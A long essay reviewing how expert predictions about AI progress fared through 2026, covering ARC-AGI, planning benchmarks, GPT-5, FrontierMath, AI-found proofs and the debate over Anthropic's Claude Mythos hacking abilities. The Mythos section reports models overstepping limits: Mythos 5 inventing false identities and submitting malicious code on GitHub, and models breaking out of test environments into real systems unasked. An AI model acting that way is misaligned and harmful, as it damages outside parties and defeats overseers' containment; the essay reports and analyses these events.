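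He called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, and wrote that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI. He also said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that it might score below 30% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. The released version of o3 scored about 3% on that set.

Models have since caught up with the later versions of the test as well.

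| Test | Date | Best results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2: harder grid puzzles | December 2025 | 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5; 54% for Gemini 3 Pro inside another company's software |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | 91.25% for the winning contest entry |
| ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions | March 2026 | Below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% in the standard set-up, 99.9% in OpenAI's preferred one |
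| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% in the standard set-up; GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% in OpenAI's preferred one |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game and the best models almost none. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. Some of the later gain came from changes in how the model was run. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up. But tripling GPT-5.5's score would still have left it below 2%, so better models probably account for most of the rise.

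ARC Prize had expected that even a successful AI would need many more moves than a person. But in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that Astra, using OpenAI's preferred set-up, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize says its expectation was wrong.

It also says that Astra is not AGI. Chollet had said before the o3 result that passing ARC would not amount to AGI, which counts against any criticism that this could be moving the goalposts. In the o3 announcement, he said AGI will have arrived when nobody can write tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that criterion, the gap has narrowed quickly. The original puzzles lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 six months. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) says the next version will test whether models can come up with new ideas. Most people also find that hard,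 so it may not be the kind of test Chollet's criterion requires.

The scores on the grid puzzles probably overstate models' ability to solve unfamiliar problems. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model used the correct colour for each of the puzzles' number codes, although the prompt never mentioned colours or ARC. Its training data must have included a lot of ARC material.

### Can language models plan?

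Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues made a more formal version of the sceptical case in a February 2024 paper, "LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks". They argued that autoregressive models cannot plan by themselves or check their own plans, and proposed pairing a model with a separate program that tests each plan and sends back the faulty ones.

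His group had been testing models since 2022 on PlanBench, a benchmark whose main task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. "Mystery" versions keep the same logic but give the objects and actions misleading names. A solver that applies the rules should do about as well on these as on the originals, while one that relies on memorized text about blocks should do much worse.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave the tests to an early version of o1 within a week of its release:

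| Problems | Best earlier language model | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three to five blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same problems with misleading names | Under 5% | 52.8% |
| The same problems with random strings as names | 0% | 37.3% |
| Six to 20 blocks, at least 20 moves | Not reported | 23.6% |
| Recognising that a goal is impossible | About 0% | 27% |

The earlier models did far worse on the renamed problems, which is strong evidence for Kambhampati's view of them. Even when the researchers told GPT-4 how to translate the strange names back into blocks, it solved only 10%. But o1 solved more than a third of the problems with random names, which it can hardly have memorized.

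Valmeekam and colleagues called this a "quantum improvement" but also listed o1's remaining weaknesses. When a goal was impossible, o1 usually produced a full plan anyway. Running o1 on a hundred problems cost $42, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer and guaranteed that each plan was correct. A month later, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that pairing o1 with an outside checker improved its performance and guaranteed that the resulting plans were correct.

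In November 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues compared GPT-5 with LAMA, one of the best-known conventional planners, on tasks from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA. It solved fewer when the researchers disguised the names in the tasks, but its performance dropped less than that of earlier models. The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore false of reasoning models. Kambhampati's practical advice to check a model's plans with a separate program still holds, because the plans can still be wrong and checking them takes little computing power.

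### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made a similar argument about reasoning models. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested them on four puzzles, making each one larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, around eight to ten discs for the Tower of Hanoi, both kinds solved almost none. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less before answering, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

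Marcus asked in the title of an essay whether this was "a knockout blow" for language models. Two objections came quickly.

One objection was about the length of the answer. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, and the researchers asked for every move. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, which fits easily within the 64,000-token limit Apple set for some of the models. Fifteen discs take 32,767, which doesn't fit. Length therefore explains failures on the largest puzzles, but not the collapse at around ten discs.

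The other objection was about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, and the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Alex Lawsen pointed this out in "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", which named Anthropic's Claude Opus as its first author. Lawsen later said he had meant the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right about River Crossing.

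The sudden collapse also has a simple statistical explanation. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve the seven-disc puzzle 88% of the time, the ten-disc puzzle 36% of the time and the 12-disc puzzle less than 2% of the time. Its score drops sharply even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which remains the most interesting of Apple's findings.

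Several groups then ran the puzzles again. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that length was no longer a problem, and the models still had trouble at around eight discs. Once the researchers left out the impossible versions of River Crossing, however, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. In November Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They used a small model with no reasoning training, told it the method, asked for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move.

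Apple's result therefore holds as a claim about how reliably the models of early 2025 could carry out a long procedure in one go, but not as a claim about what such models can do at all. Lawsen also reported that the models could write a short program to print the solution for 15 discs. Marcus didn't deny this, but he counted it as a success for combining neural networks with symbols.

### GPT-5

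When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Altman said using it felt like talking to a "PhD-level expert" on any topic. He also said it still lacked something important for AGI, such as the ability to keep learning while in use.

GPT-5 disappointed many people. The component that chose between quick answers and longer reasoning broke down on the first day, and Altman said this made the model seem much less capable than it was. Two days after the release, Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Bill Gates had been very impressed by GPT-4, but he had already said in October 2023 that the technology might have reached a plateau, while adding that he could be wrong.

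METR's measurements show why GPT-5 looked like a plateau. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its estimates were about five minutes for GPT-4, an hour and a half for o3, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The gain over GPT-4 was large, but OpenAI had already released most of it in earlier models such as o3. People who compared GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old, saw a modest improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling.

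In December 2025 Epoch AI published a direct test of the plateau view. Epoch combined many benchmarks into a single index and found that the best models had gained about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. By this measure, progress nearly doubled in speed during the period when sceptics saw a stall. The index has no natural unit, so "doubled" shouldn't be taken too literally, but METR's task lengths, which come from different tests, also began to rise faster in late 2024.

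The faster trend has continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, wrote that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether it would last, and that his forecasts had been too low because he had chosen a midpoint between the two possibilities. By April 2026 the best model could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR had estimated that GPT-5 could reach that success rate only on tasks of less than half an hour.

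The main weakness of this evidence is that most benchmarks consist of tasks a computer can mark, the kind Marcus had expected reasoning models to do well on. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. Even so, anyone who concluded in August 2025 that capabilities had levelled off was wrong within months. Marcus's narrower points about GPT-5, that it still made things up and wasn't AGI, were correct.

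Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "PhD-level expert" holds up on some tests but not others. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, GPT-5 outscored people with PhDs in the relevant subjects, but o1 had done that a year earlier. Work is a harder test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models, all more than a year newer than GPT-5, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks taken from its own work. Altman was wrong if "PhD-level expert" means someone an employer could rely on.

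### Does the progress count against the sceptics?

Several sceptics have argued that the success of reasoning models confirms their criticism. They say they were criticising pure language models, which only learn to predict text, and that the systems that succeeded are hybrids with reinforcement learning, tools and the ability to run code. Marcus made this argument in July 2025 in an essay called "How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI".

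Code execution supports this defence better than reinforcement learning does. A model that runs code is a hybrid in Marcus's broad sense, but reinforcement learning only changes the network's weights, and the trained model still writes one token at a time, as GPT-3 did.

In his o3 announcement, Chollet guessed that the model searched through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged them, and that it depended on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts. He concluded that "architecture is everything". But Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on the same day that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning. A month later DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning could be enough. It rewarded an existing language model for correct answers, without changing its architecture or using any human examples of reasoning, and the model's AIME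 score rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek had also tried a search method like the one Chollet described, but abandoned it.

Whether the defence works for a particular statement depends on what the speaker had excluded before reasoning models appeared.

| Original statement | What it left out at the time | Does the defence work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Hybrids with symbolic parts | Only where success depends on running code; reinforcement learning of this kind is deep learning |
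| LeCun, March 2023: autoregressive models will fall out of use | Models that generate text in some other way | No; reasoning models are autoregressive |
| Kambhampati, February 2024: language models can't plan | Models paired with an outside checker | Not for plans that o1 made alone |
| Chollet, June 2024: doubtful that a language model will score 80% on ARC within a year | Systems that build new programs as they go | Largely |
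| Plateau reports, November 2024 | Ways of improving models other than pre-training | Yes |

Kambhampati's group began to treat "large reasoning models" as a separate category in its September 2024 paper, a week after OpenAI released o1 and presented it as a new kind of model. But the group drew this distinction after the result, so it can't make an earlier prediction correct. Kambhampati has since argued, more convincingly, that reinforcement learning builds the outside checker's verdicts into the model during training. This explains well why the method works, although his 2024 paper did not predict that it would.

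GPT-6 Astra used symbols to play the ARC-AGI-3 games, as Marcus wanted models to do, but nobody had built them in. In the standard set-up, Astra could not run code. According to ARC Prize, it invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the objects, the rules and the planned moves, and worked from that. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers.

Chollet has the best claim to the defence because he described what was missing three months before o1 appeared. He told Patel that the way forward was a "hybrid system" that could work out new solutions on the spot. But he expected its outer structure to be a conventional search through programs, guided by neural networks, and he called this part of the problem very hard and "unobvious". Patel answered that his friends in the field also thought scaling wasn't enough. They expected developers to add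 reinforcement learning that rewarded chains of reasoning for ending in a correct answer, and thought this would be fairly straightforward and take a couple of years at most. They agreed with Chollet about what pure language models lacked but thought it would be easier to add, and they were right about that.

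## How have judgements of the 2026 models held up so far?

The models of 2026 are less than a year old, so any assessment of expert judgements about them is provisional, but there is already useful evidence on two subjects. In computer security, experts argued about whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was as dangerous as the company said. In mathematics, AI proved results in the autumn that researchers in a large survey had expected to take about three decades.

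### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Breaking into software requires finding a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and then building an exploit, which turns the mistake into a working attack. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, and people arguing about Mythos often confused the two skills.

Anthropic claimed a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. They also reported that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did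 so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to produce an attack overnight and had a working one in the morning.

Carlini and colleagues called this "a watershed moment for security". They expected defenders to gain the most in the long run, but thought attackers might gain first if companies released such models carelessly. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers.

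Outsiders had to take most of this on trust, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic couldn't safely describe those. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its secret reports so that people could later check that the reports had existed in April. Outside contractors had also reviewed 198 reports, and in 89% of them they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model had.

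### The first reactions

Yann LeCun, who had left Meta by then, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was replying to a post in which the security company AISLE said that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis.

Gary Marcus was more specific. The day after the announcement, Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, argued that:

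- the test had been much easier than a real attack, because it ran with "sandboxing" turned off;
- open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did;
- Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

A sandbox is a barrier that stops a compromised part of a program from reaching the rest of the computer. Marcus's first point is fair for the 181 Firefox exploits, but it doesn't cover everything Carlini and colleagues reported, because they also described an exploit that did get through a browser's sandboxes. Marcus objected to the panic, but he accepted that the demonstration proved a need for better regulation and security.

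Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the announcement "very much a PR play" that had worked on reporters in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, posted on 13 April. But he also wrote that the new models really could write effective exploits without human help, and that the people who were panicking were right about the problem, if not necessarily about the date. Four days later, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he and David Lie asked how often the model reported flaws in code that had none, a figure Anthropic had left out.

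### Small models and the same flaws

LeCun, Marcus and Schneier all relied on AISLE's tests. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small or cheap models the code containing a serious flaw that Mythos had found in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one of the eight explained it fully and another explained most of it.

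The models therefore saw the same flaws that Mythos had found, but they didn't have to look for them. Mythos had worked through each program's source code, while Fort gave the other models only the relevant function and explained what it was for. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a former penetration tester, points out that the prompt in the OpenBSD test also specified which part of the arithmetic to think about. Fort said plainly that his tests did not show small models finding and exploiting such flaws by themselves, but many people who cited him left this out.

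The original test also didn't check for false alarms. After a reader raised this, Fort showed six of the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD code three times each. Only one model recognised in all three runs that the flaw had been fixed, while three models reported a flaw every time.

False alarms matter a great deal when a model has to search a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which have a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags half of the sound functions produces about 5,000 reports, of which 0.2% are real. If it flags only 1% of the sound functions, it produces about 110 reports, of which 9% are real. Fort argues that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will beat one brilliant detective. Using many adequate models works only if something else filters their reports, and AISLE sells a system that does this.

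Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, ran a test closer to what Mythos had done. According to the forum essay, it gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed to the right function. The contrast with AISLE's results suggests that the models in AISLE's test relied heavily on Fort's explanations and hints.

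AISLE had a commercial interest in its result, since its business depends on the surrounding system mattering more than the model. According to the forum essay, Schneier apparently advises the company. But AISLE had a record from before Mythos. Fort lists more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that by June the company had found six of the 18 latest flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. This supports the claim that experts using ordinary models could already find serious flaws, which is more modest than the claim LeCun endorsed.

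### "Incremental"

The best evidence on how far Mythos Preview went beyond earlier models comes from tests that also included Opus 4.6. Two of the testers were outside Anthropic: the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Mozilla, which makes Firefox. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control. AISI thinks this would take a person about 20 hours. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how it used both models to search its own code.

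| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working exploits from known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Open-source targets where the model took full control | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | AISI |
| Simulated attack finished, in ten attempts | 0 | 3 | AISI |
| Flaws fixed in one version of Firefox | 22 | 271 | Mozilla |

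The judgement that Mythos Preview was "incremental" was wrong about its ability to build exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also explained that some careful people had found the two models equal because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April.

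"Incremental" may be the right word for the progress in finding flaws. Schneier called Mozilla's 271 fixes "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free computing into the programme, so some of the rise may come from people searching harder. Mozilla judged the model as capable as the best human researchers, and said it had found nothing that such a researcher could not have found.

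In the spring, Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already checked the code, so there may have been little left to find. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos was better than those tools. In June, Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Nobody outside Anthropic had the data to establish his claim, and Semgrep's test is evidence against it.

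Marcus's third point was about the model as a whole. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete software tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. The interval was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because METR had almost run out of long enough tasks, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains. Even 8.5 hours is a large gain over GPT-5's roughly two hours, but the interval is too wide to tell how much of the gain came with Mythos and how much with the models in between.

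LeCun's remark doesn't say which of Anthropic's claims was a delusion. If he meant the claim about exploits, he was wrong.

### "Dangerous"

In its warning, Anthropic claimed that the model could carry out serious attacks and predicted that the next few years might be "tumultuous" for security.

The capability claim has held up, within limits. AISI's simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside. A month later, a newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation, of an industrial plant, in three of ten. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, no model had done that before.

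Further evidence came by accident in the summer. During an AISI evaluation in July, the successor model, Mythos 5, invented false identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a public website where programmers share software. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this behaviour severe. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four other cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases with their own models.

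These cases answer one of Marcus's objections, since the systems were real, but they don't show what the models could do against a well-defended target. Anthropic's April warning was mainly about people misusing the model, whereas in the summer cases nobody had asked for an attack on an outside system, and the models pressed on with the task anyway. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is less likely to break out of its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

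The forecast of a tumultuous period is still unresolved. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only two of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or its partners that attackers had used by late September (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). Marcus was right that there was no immediate catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that Mythos would have been harmless, because the public never had it without safeguards. GPT-5.5 is a slightly better test. It was about as good at hacking as the early version of Mythos Preview, and no disaster followed when OpenAI released it widely.

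### "Marketing"

Schneier and Marcus were right that the announcement was excellent publicity. No test of the model can show whether publicity was Anthropic's main purpose, and the critics disagreed about that. LeCun's phrase implies that Anthropic had fooled itself, while Marcus wrote "I feel that we were played".

In June, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, described the pattern as "scare, hype, release" and compared it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, in which some of Anthropic's founders took part. The comparison is fair about the publicity, but the model on sale had safeguards against hacking. In an October test on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, similar safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks for ordinary customers, while the model completed 34 of the 50 for approved testers. So Anthropic did not simply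 release what it had called too dangerous to release, though such a test doesn't show how well the safeguards withstand a determined attacker.

The critics have a better case about results. Anthropic presented Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos, as a way to secure the world's most important software. According to a mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2026), Anthropic's public dashboard on 22 May listed 1,596 flaws it had reported to open-source projects and 97 it knew the projects had fixed. By 2 November the company said it had found 37,966. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Garrity went through the public list behind this figure and counted 5,276 genuine, distinct flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4%.

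The figure is low partly because it depends on how much time people have to check and fix flaws, as well as on the model's skill. Anthropic said in October that it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand, and volunteers maintain many open-source projects. The list is also an incomplete record of fixes. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than the list's total for all projects. Anthropic estimates that its partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, but that number comes from a survey of some of the partners, so it isn't comparable with Garrity's count.

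By early November, Stenberg had received 45 more reports from Anthropic about curl. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 described no vulnerability, and he had confirmed six as minor. Anthropic was claiming at the time that 94.2% of its findings were real. New flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, which can explain why Anthropic found so few but doesn't excuse the number of false reports. Those false reports also show why Schneier and Lie were right to ask in April for the false-alarm rate.

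Overall, Anthropic described the model's attacking skill accurately in April. The publicity around Glasswing was much less accurate about how soon that skill would make ordinary software safer.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 because few existing mathematics tests were still hard for models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write several hundred new problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2%.

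Epoch AI asked several leading mathematicians about the problems. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging" and expected them to resist AI for several years at least. Timothy Gowers said that getting even one right would be well beyond what AI could do at the time. Models had already solved a few, so his claim was literally false, but he had probably seen harder ones. Richard Borcherds said that answering such questions is not quite the same as coming up with original proofs.

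Models solved most of the problems in less than two years. In December 2024 OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3, but it had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the version of o3 that customers received. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A model that scores 94% must have solved at least three quarters of the hardest problems, which made up about a quarter of the set and may have been the only ones Tao had in mind.

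Todd, who also underestimated this progress, thinks he misread the low scores because he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Converting the scores to odds also shows this. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. By the end of 2025 the odds were 2 to 3, about 33 times better, and nine months later they were 47 to 3, about 23 times better again. Someone who took the 2% to mean that AI had barely started would have missed that progress on this measure was fairly steady, and somewhat faster towards the end.

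### "Pure fantasy"

According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted AI's recent progress on unsolved mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The part about mathematics came true within about fourteen months, so Marcus was badly wrong to dismiss it.

"Pure fantasy" is as strong as "never", so it gets the same poor Brier score, between 0.72 and 0.94. Schmidt's success is harder to weigh because he invests in AI and Todd picked out his forecast after it had come true. We would need Schmidt's other predictions from the same period to know whether he is a good forecaster.

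### The proofs of autumn 2026

FrontierMath had not settled Borcherds's point, since a model that can answer difficult questions may still be unable to prove anything new. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering such questions and proving new results, and gave AI only a 7% chance of a breakthrough on this scale by the end of 2027. Four results between September and November closed most of that gap.

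The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, was to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. In September OpenAI published a 166-page proof that the answer is no, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The prize rules allow such a force, but the case without one is still open. Aaronson (2026) estimates in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the computing cost OpenAI at least $15 million. The proof also builds on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI disagrees with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University about how much he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic contributed.

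In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of a formula's *n* variables makes the formula true. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had brought this down to about 1.3ⁿ, which still grows exponentially, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth. The new method's running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than *n*, which is less than exponential. An Anthropic model had found its own version of the core method ten days earlier, with no human input. Computer scientists had trusted the hypothesis enough to base many other results on it, so the experts had been wrong about their own subject as well as about AI.

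On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, which remains open. The proofs concern two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Determinants of large tables are easy to compute, but the proofs show that permanents are not, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in his field, "for now". The fourth result is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude had proved three days earlier.

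These proofs refute any claim that language models can only reproduce solutions they have read, because no solution existed for them to read. But they fit Marcus's observation in February 2025 that reasoning models were doing best where a computer could check the answer, since all four proofs come with versions that software can check. Research without such a check may progress more slowly, and the proofs provide little evidence about it either way.

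### Aaronson's account of his error

Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had mocked Noam Chomsky for dismissing ChatGPT, published his reassessment on 15 September, before three of the four proofs. He recalled that twenty years earlier, he and his most sceptical colleagues would have told anyone worried about AI taking over the world that there would be warning signs first, and that people could start worrying then. The signs would be events such as AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, or AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. He wrote that both had now happened and that the sceptics could not go back on what they would have said ("No backsies").

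He described his new view as the sceptical position of 2006, updated for the evidence. He no longer expects anyone ever to need him to prove a theorem. He also wrote that he had been wrong about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, had been right.

Few experts have admitted an error as fully as Aaronson did. He also named the signs that should have changed his mind, which makes the admission more useful, although he reconstructed them from memory rather than quoting a dated prediction. He could not yet explain why he had been wrong, so other forecasters can't learn from his account which step of the reasoning to distrust.

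His conclusions also go further than the signs support. He said that the "Singularity", a runaway transformation of the world by AI, had already started, though he allowed that it was very unevenly distributed and that he still had to unload the dishwasher. AI agents that escape and models that prove theorems are good evidence that AI has become very capable, but they are weaker evidence that the Singularity has started.

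### What LeCun and Marcus say is still missing

LeCun's position has changed little. In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he has raised about $1 billion for a company, AMI, to build "world models", which are meant to learn, as children and animals do, how the physical world behaves. He now has a large financial interest in language models reaching a limit, just as Anthropic and OpenAI have one in language models continuing to improve.

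LeCun argues that text is too limited a source of data because a four-year-old has already taken in about as much through the eyes as all the text used to train a large language model. A child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun usually estimates that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. But neighbouring moments of vision are nearly identical, so bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason.

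The autumn proofs don't contradict LeCun's present claim, because mathematics consists of symbols. His older examples would test it better: he has often said that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without being trained for it. In a fair test, a robot run by a language model would work in an unfamiliar kitchen after the same amount of practice as a child. The testers would also have to decide beforehand whether a model trained on video as well as text still counts as a language model, since his earlier forecast about the table failed for models trained on text alone.

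Marcus also says that language models lack a world model, but he uses the term differently, to mean a stable internal record of objects, people and rules that a system keeps up to date and reasons from. In a June 2025 essay, he gave the example of chatbots that can recite the rules of chess but still make illegal moves. The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept on the ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against this general claim, although they are also symbols of the kind he favours. His claim that models remain unreliable is easier to test and has held up better. Seven months after Anthropic announced a watershed, some of the most capable models still produced Stenberg's 19 false alarms.

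## Do wagers, self-graded predictions and bulk counts of claims agree?

A bet fixes its terms before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can choose a convenient quotation afterwards. Gary Marcus has proposed or made several bets about AI, and the economist Bryan Caplan made a well-known one about his exams. Marcus also grades his own predictions, and a dataset published in March 2026 covers his newsletter since 2022. He does well by some of these measures and badly by others, although they mostly test the same opinions.

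### The bet Musk ignored

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk told Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 that it wouldn't. He named five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
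- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Musk would win the bet if AI could do at least three of the tasks. Other people soon matched Marcus's stake, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer at the higher sum in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk did not accept. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three.

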